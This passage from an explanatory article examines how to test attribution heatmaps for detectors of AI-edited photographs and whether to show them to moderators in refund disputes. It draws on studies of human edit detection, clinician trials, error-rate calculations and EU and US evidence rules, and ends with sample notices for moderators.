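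That average is a little more favourable to the ensemble, which beats the centre blob by about 0.07 on caught edits and loses by about 0.03 on missed ones. One would expect this if the map benefits from a detector that responds. Edit size probably doesn't explain the difference, because the random map's score roughly tracks the edited area and is no higher for caught edits. But the difference has no interval, so it is only weak evidence.

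The first-fix detector caught 20 of the 368 edits in this run, and under end-to-end scoring every real method scores only between 0.02 and 0.03 on it. The region ensemble gets 0.032, the centre blob 0.031 and the random map 0.011. Even a perfect map would get only 20 / 368 = 0.054, so the low scores reflect the detector's misses and are almost no evidence about the quality of the maps.

These averages exclude genuine photographs that the detector wrongly flags. Such photographs have no edited pixels, so pixel AP is undefined and the software returns no value. The averages therefore leave out maps that could be shown to a moderator as evidence against an honest customer.

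### When the mask is not the edit

Some tools also change a lot outside the reference mask. For gpt-image-2, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lies outside the mask, compared with 1.14% for flux and 0.19% for bria. In 37 of the 368 edits, more of the change lies outside the mask than inside.

Leakage limits the score that even an ideal map can achieve. If a map spread its relevance evenly over every changed pixel, its relevance mass would be 0.655 on an image with 34.5% leakage and 0.998 on one with 0.19%. The problem is worst for small edits because most edits between 1% and 5% came from gpt-image-2. Small edits are also where the region ensemble does best. Kuturin and colleagues call the masks the weakest part of their work and use the scores only to compare methods.

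Only some editing tools alter the image outside the mask. Nebioglu and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion distorted the area around an eye when it was instructed to edit only the nose. They also point out that tools such as Photoshop's Generative Fill restore the original background, so for those tools the mask is a fair target for an attribution map.

An alternative is to compute the target from the pixels themselves. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning*, subtract the edited image from the original and mark each pixel where the difference exceeds a threshold τ:

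M_τ(x, y) = 1 if |I_original(x, y) − I_edited(x, y)| > τ, and 0 otherwise

A low threshold includes faint changes, and a high one keeps only strong ones. Re-evaluating existing systems against thresholded targets showed that masks had made some scores too high and others too low.

Pixel differences also have faults. If a tool replaces a black oven with another black oven, few pixels change much, although the entire object is artificial. Shang and colleagues discard pairs in which the changed pixels overlap too little with the mask, which removes some of these cases from the test. They also realign the images first, because some generators shift the picture slightly, which makes everything appear changed.

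*PromptForge-350k* (2026), a dataset of images edited by written instruction, compares the original and edited images using features from the DINOv3 encoder, so that small pixel changes outside the intended edit do not count, whereas Shang and colleagues treat such changes as part of the edit. The better target depends on the purpose. A moderator needs to know whether the eggs changed, so small differences in the tabletop are irrelevant. But a detector may respond to those differences, and a faithful map should then mark them.

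It is safest to score the maps against more than one target. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) did this for nine systems that locate edits. It mainly found that these systems locate plausible edits less well than ones that look wrong, and this held in 26 of 27 comparisons when it replaced its original masks with thresholded pixel differences. Kuturin and colleagues measured how far each edit leaked outside its mask but did not rescore their maps against the changed pixels, so the region ensemble and the centre blob might not tie if scored against a different target.

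### How researchers usually score deepfake explanations

Much of the work on explaining deepfake detectors avoids masks. The framework in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* instead measures how easily someone can fool the detector by altering the highlighted areas:

1. Take a fake face that the detector has classified correctly, and compute a map.
2. Divide the image into segments of similar pixels and average the map's scores in each segment.
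3. Add faint noise to the one, two or three highest-scoring segments, adjusting it for up to 50 rounds to push the detector towards "real".
4. Measure the detector's accuracy on the altered images. A lower accuracy means a better map.

The noise is nearly invisible, so it avoids the conspicuous blurred patches of an ordinary deletion test. *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris, 2025) uses the same framework, detector and images to test modified explanation methods. The modified methods replace regions with parts of an image that already fools the detector, whereas the original methods blur or cover them. The table gives the detector's accuracy after an attack on three segments, for two of the four types of fake. Before the attack, it was about 0.98 for both.

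| Method | DeepFakes, original | DeepFakes, modified | Face2Face, original | Face2Face, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.245 | 0.205 | 0.484 | 0.392 |
| SHAP | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.637 | 0.482 |
| SOBOL | 0.490 | 0.383 | 0.512 | 0.555 |
| RISE | 0.686 | 0.618 | 0.622 | 0.784 |

Like deletion, this test measures influence and does not compare the map with the manipulated area. Both papers nevertheless claim that the best maps mark that area well, and each supports the claim with four example fakes. Neither reports a result for randomly chosen or central segments. Noise in any three segments might fool the detector fairly often, so without such a baseline it is unclear how much of the fall in accuracy comes from the map.

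The comparison may also favour LIME, because LIME scores the same kind of whole segments that the test attacks, while the other methods' scores have to be averaged over segments first. The modified methods have a similar advantage because they use the same attack technique as the test. Tsigos and colleagues reply that one attack covers the whole image and the other only a few segments. This difference reduces the circularity but probably does not remove it.

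The choice of images also affects the ranking. An earlier framework by Gowrisankar and Thing explains the detector's classification of the genuine version of a face, then attacks the same areas in the fake. On a sample of 150 DeepFakes images, LIME was the best of five methods under the newer framework and the worst under the older one.

Restricting the test to correctly detected fakes leaves out the ones the detector misses. That matters little for this detector, which catches 92% to 98% of the fakes, but it would exclude more than 60% of the local edits for the selected detector in the Kuturin study. Scoring only the remaining edits may overstate how well the map locates edits, as it does for the region ensemble, whose pixel AP is 0.53 on caught edits and 0.47 overall.

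It also leaves out false alarms, which matter more in a dispute. If a detector wrongly flags a genuine photograph of broken eggs, adding faint noise to the shells the map highlights may well change the verdict to "real". The map would then pass the test even though the customer edited nothing.

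## What to show a reviewer

A map that passes every test is worth showing only if it helps the moderator decide the dispute. Kuturin and colleagues tested no moderators, so their study does not show whether a map helps. There is related evidence from people who judged edited photographs without a map and from clinicians who received image explanations along with a model's diagnosis.

### How well people spot edits

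Nebioglu and colleagues asked 153 people from ten countries to judge 20 photographs each, one at a time, as real or AI-edited, with no time limit and no feedback. Participants correctly identified 71.6% of the genuine photographs as real. The table gives the share of edits they recognised, first in the editing tool's ordinary output and then after the researchers pasted the original pixels back outside the edited region.

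| Photographs | Ordinary edits | Original background restored |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.8% | 56.2% |
| Large edits | 68.1% | 59.4% |
| Small edits | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Faces, edit elsewhere in the picture | 70.6% | 55.1% |
| Street scenes, edit away from signs and text | 61.7% | 56.5% |
| Indoor scenes | 57.9% | 57.3% |

Participants flagged edits with a restored background about twice as often as genuine photographs (56.2% against 28.4%), so they did notice something. The researchers describe 56.2% as close to guessing, because a coin toss would score 50%, but the rate for genuine photographs is the fairer comparison.

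If 5% of customers' photographs were edited, only 9% of the photographs that looked suspicious to a moderator with these rates would be edited. Kuturin and colleagues also quizzed each other informally on wholly generated images and answered correctly about 60–70% of the time. A moderator therefore can't be expected to check a heatmap by looking closely at the red area.

The participants had only one picture and no story to compare it with. A moderator with several photographs of the same object could do better than these figures suggest, like the potter who noticed that the shards did not add up to a whole mug.

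### What image explanations did for clinicians

In a refund dispute, a map would be most valuable when the detector is wrong, because it might reveal the mistake. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on hospital clinicians. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive AI predictions with explanations and 231 to receive predictions alone. The clinicians, from 13 US states, read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause in each case was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers supplied six AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from models with a deliberate systematic bias.

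The standard model's predictions and explanations together raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided baseline. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not mitigate the harm. A biased model resembles a detector that has learned a shortcut, a fault an attribution map should expose. Sarah Jabbour concluded in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that there is "still a lot to be done to develop better explanation tools".

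The gain of 4.4 points combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment that separates them. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. With the map, they made about seven more correct readings out of 875, a difference that was not statistically significant. The order of the three conditions was fixed, so even this small gain could come from seeing the scans again.

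*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports a similar result. Plain AI support raised clinicians' average balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, although 31 of the 109 participants did worse with it. Adding explanations produced no significant further change in accuracy (P = 0.34), but it did increase clinicians' trust and confidence. This could do harm in a dispute, because a moderator who is more confident but no more accurate will be less willing to listen to an honest customer.

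People's ratings of an explanation are therefore a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. The same review mentions a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust, yet Grad-CAM failed the deletion test on the selected detector in the Kuturin study. The tasks differ, but the example shows people can like a method whether or not it describes the model. Only 8 of the studies in the review (15.7%) had a low risk of bias.

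None of these experiments involved forged photographs, and clinicians can check a marked area of a scan against their medical knowledge, while moderators have no comparable knowledge of the traces AI editing leaves. A trial with moderators would settle more, and could randomly assign them to see the verdict alone, the verdict with a tested map, or the verdict with a centred blob presented as a map. If the blob changed as many decisions as the tested map, the changes would be due to the persuasiveness of seeing a picture. The trial should include many false alarms, report accuracy on them separately, and use the platform's real screens. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiographers, participants used their own devices and saw images one at a time without being able to go back, and their accuracy was lower than in comparable research.

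### Showing the verdict with its error rates

The simplest policy is to show no map and give the reviewer the verdict with a measured estimate of how often such verdicts are right. The medical studies strongly support this, since most of the benefit came with the prediction and the maps added little or nothing.

The estimate depends on how common forgeries are. Let π be the share of photographs that customers have edited, h the detector's hit rate on such edits and f its rate of false alarms on genuine photographs. Then

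P(edited | detector fires) = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

The selected detector caught 39% of local edits, and a closely related detector wrongly flagged 0.76% of genuine photographs. At these rates, a flag is right 73% of the time if 5% of the photographs are edited, but only 34% of the time if 1% are. A platform has to estimate π, the share of photographs that are edited, from its own disputes, for example by thoroughly investigating a random sample of claims.

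The policy has two drawbacks. An average can hide a group of photographs on which the detector does badly. For wholly generated images from one generator, mai-image-2.5, the selected detector's PR-AUC was only 0.366, compared with 0.892 over all generators. Part of the gap arises because PR-AUC tends to be lower when fakes are rarer. Also, a customer who hears only that a detector is right 73% of the time has nothing specific to answer and can only reply that this is one of the other cases.

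### Showing only maps that have passed

A heatmap can make the accusation more specific. If it marks the broken eggs, the moderator can ask for a close-up, and the customer can explain what is there. If it marks a watermark in the corner, the moderator has a reason to doubt the verdict. A platform can keep these advantages and exclude maps that merely look convincing by showing only maps that passed the earlier tests.

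Most of the time and effort goes into testing. The researchers' region ensemble takes about 12 seconds per photograph, the deletion test adds to that, and the developer has to repeat the validation for each new version of the detector.

Passing also does not make the verdict more likely to be right. For that, maps would have to pass more often on forgeries than on false alarms:

odds(edited | fires and map passes) = odds(edited | fires) × P(map passes | fires, edited) / P(map passes | fires, genuine)

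Suppose a flag alone is right 73% of the time, or odds of 2.7 to 1. If maps pass for 60% of correctly flagged edits and 60% of false alarms, a passing map leaves the odds unchanged. If they pass for only 20% of false alarms, a passing map raises the odds to 8.1 to 1, and the flag is right 89% of the time. Kuturin and colleagues did not measure the ratio of these two pass rates. Until a platform has measured it, the moderator should not treat a passing map as confirmation of the flag, or a missing map as evidence for the customer.

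Showing a reviewer words instead of colours may not be safer. Vanian and colleagues break a face detector's score into contributions from 16 learned features and give them names such as "fake-mouth". When they transplanted the feature values of one image into the internal representation of another, the detector's prediction matched the first image's in 87.34% of cases, which is good evidence that the features matter to the detector. The evidence for the names is weaker. The "fake-mouth" feature overlaps most with the lower lip, but only by 0.07 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A moderator who read "fake-mouth" would probably assume a much closer connection.

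### Showing the output of a model that locates edits

A platform could instead train a separate model to mark edited pixels, using photographs whose edited regions are known. Such a model suits the moderator's question better than an attribution map, which is a by-product of a detector trained only to classify whole images. The model needs one run per image, and developers can directly measure how often it is right.

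Accuracy is modest so far. Nebioglu and colleagues trained four networks for this task and measured intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. All four averaged below 0.5. EfficientNet reached 0.466 when trained on ordinary edits and 0.486 when trained on edits with the original background restored. For regions of equal size, a score of 0.486 means that about two thirds of each lies in the overlap. The researchers attribute the low scores partly to using networks designed for classification, so specialised models may do better. But Kuturin and colleagues cite Țânțaru and colleagues (2024), who found that maps trained only on whole-image labels became less accurate on new generators and datasets.

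A locator's output does not explain the detector's score, because it comes from a different model. The detector may respond to a trace across the whole frame while the locator marks the eggs because of something else. The locator also needs its own false-alarm rate, the share of genuine photographs in which it marks anything. Without this rate, a marked patch on an honest customer's photograph would look like a second, independent piece of evidence against the customer.

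### Showing the original or a record of the file's history

The unedited photograph is the most useful thing to show a reviewer. If one version shows a single cracked egg and the other shows a whole broken tray, the reviewer doesn't need a heatmap. A provenance record, which a camera or editing program attaches to a file to describe how it was made, can also help. Neither the photograph nor the record depends on a detector's accuracy.

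The main difficulty is that the customer has the original, and a dishonest customer will not send it. Hosting services can lose a file's history when they re-encode uploads, as the marketplace in the Kuturin study did, so a missing record should not count against anyone. A record that an AI tool processed the file also does not show whether the tool made the eggs look broken or just brightened the picture. A platform can partly get around these problems by asking for a new photograph from another angle or a short video. This takes honest customers time, and it fails if they have already thrown the eggs away.

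These policies can be combined. Every verdict should come with error rates, since the other information is hard to interpret without them. After a flag, the best next step is to request the original or a new photograph, because this can clear an honest customer. A locator or a tested map can help a moderator decide what to ask for, but the medical evidence gives little reason to expect either to improve the final decision.

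### What the rules require

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (2022) governs some of these decisions. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes a user's content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons, including the facts behind the decision and any use of automated means. Article 20 requires online platforms, except small businesses, to accept complaints for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on those complaints, so software alone cannot make them. Neither article mentions heatmaps. Article 17 covers the removal of a review photograph as fake, but it is less clear whether it covers the refusal of a refund.

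US federal courts have no special rule for AI-generated evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has proposed one, Rule 707, for AI output that a party presents without an expert witness. If the output would count as expert testimony coming from a person, the party would have to show that it is helpful, based on sufficient data, and produced by reliable methods that were applied reliably. The rule would probably cover a detector's verdict presented by a moderator who does not understand the detector.

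The rule is not in force and may never be. After public comments, the committee revised the draft in May 2026 but did not publish it for another round of comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version was more than three years away. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, critics had objected that the original draft could cover routine evidence such as surveillance footage and that expert witnesses would be too expensive for poorer parties. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the committee heard from panels of experts on 15 October, who struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

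The committee's explanatory note is still a useful checklist. It covers whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access. Under the note, courts should usually find a system unreliable if nobody can explain how it reached its result, but an expert can overcome this by describing the training and showing, for example through validation studies, that the error rate is low. Nothing in the draft suggests that a heatmap could substitute for measured error rates.

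The committee is also holding in reserve a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. A party who calls a photograph fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party relying on the photograph would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. The committee sees no need for the rule yet, and only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had dealt with such a challenge. At the October meeting, representatives of OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could make evidence much harder to authenticate (also covered in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI*, 2026).

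This two-step procedure would suit refund disputes, although platforms are not bound by it. The platform would need real grounds for suspicion before asking the customer for proof. By the earlier calculation, a flag from the selected detector might be enough if 5% of photographs are edited, since it would be right 73% of the time. If only 1% are edited, a flag would not be enough, even with a heatmap.

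### What belongs in the file with a map

Other people, including the person who hears an appeal, must be able to check a map from its record. The next table shows such a record for the egg photograph, with invented figures. The eggs fill about 10% of the frame.

| Entry | Egg photograph |
|---|---|
| Score and threshold | logit +1.5, threshold 0 |
| Re-saved copies | above the threshold in 8 of 8 |
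| Hit rate on edits of this size | 111 of 300 test edits covering 5–15% of the frame (37%) |
| False alarms | 8 of 1,000 genuine customer photographs |
| Effect of deleting the marked area | logit falls by 2.3, using average colour |
| Control | largest fall at 99 other positions is 0.9 |
| Label | explains the score, does not locate an edit |
| For reproduction | original file, raw map, method and settings, detector version |

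The hit rate should come from enough test edits of about the same size as the disputed damage, rather than the size of the red area, because the map may cover only part of an edit. With 111 hits in 300 edits, the 95% interval runs from about 32% to 43%. The Kuturin test set has only four edits that cover up to 1% of the frame. Even if a detector missed all four, its true hit rate could still be about 50%, so a platform could not quote a rate for edits that small.

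The record gives the fall in logit units, because a percentage would hide its size as a stretched colour scale does. It includes the raw map so others can check the picture against it. Kuturin and colleagues acknowledge that their own work falls short here, because they keep their raw results on a computing cluster instead of in the code repository. Outsiders can therefore check the procedure from the source but not the result.

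A map can be labelled "explains the score" only if it gave a clear result in the deletion test, and "locates an edit" only if its method has beaten a centred blob on test edits of the same size. The region ensemble's overall tie with the blob would not be enough for the second label.

The file must also allow an empty map. If no area has a measurable effect, the screen should show the photograph without colours and with this sentence:

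> The map is empty because no single area had a measurable effect on the score.

If the map is blank because the software failed, the screen should report the failure instead.

### Three cases, with the wording

The following notices are for the moderator who decides the egg claim. They use the invented test results from the table and assume that 5% of the photographs in such disputes are edited. If the customer appeals, they should receive the same text.

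In the first case, the detector did not fire.

> The detector did not flag this photograph, which scored −2.1. It flags photographs that score above 0. This does not show that the photograph is genuine, because the detector missed 189 of 300 AI edits of about this size in our tests. The claim should be decided on the other evidence.

With these error rates, a negative result lowers the chance of an edit only from 5% to about 3%, so a green tick or the word "authentic" would badly overstate the result. The notice includes no map, even though a detector can respond to an edit without flagging the image. A map with the eggs in red beside the words "not flagged" would encourage the moderator to overrule the threshold. Developers can still use such maps to study missed forgeries.

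In the second case, the detector fired on a cue spread over the frame. The developer knows from tests with restored backgrounds that this detector can react to such a cue, and no area stands out in the deletion test.

> The detector flagged this photograph for possible AI processing because it scored +4.0, and the detector flags any score above 0. We covered 100 areas of the photograph, one at a time, and none lowered the score by more than 0.5, so this test does not link the score to the eggs. Harmless AI tools, such as one that brightens a picture, can cause this result, so it is not a reason to refuse the refund. The next step is to ask the customer for the original file or a new photograph of the eggs.

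The notice leaves out how often such flags are right. The false-alarm rate in the table comes from genuine photographs in general, and it could be much higher for those that customers have improved with an AI tool. A platform would have to test the detector on such photographs to give a figure. An attribution map would add little, since even an accurate one would be nearly flat.

In the third case, the detector fired and the map passed. The screen shows the photograph with an outline around the eggs.

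> The detector flagged this photograph as a possible AI edit because its score, +1.5, is above 0. We estimate that 7 in 10 of the photographs it flags are edited. The outlined area had an unusually large effect on the score. Covering it with a plain colour lowered the score by 2.3, to −0.8, while covering any of 99 other areas of the same size and shape lowered it by at most 0.9. The outline explains the score but does not show that the customer edited this area. We suggest asking for the original file or a new photograph before refusing the refund.

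An outline is better than a heatmap here because the deletion test covered the area as a whole and doesn't support differences in colour within it. With a heatmap, a moderator might read a deep red spot on one egg as the exact place where the customer used the tool.

The estimate of 7 in 10 comes from the detector's error rates and applies to all flagged photographs, with or without a map.
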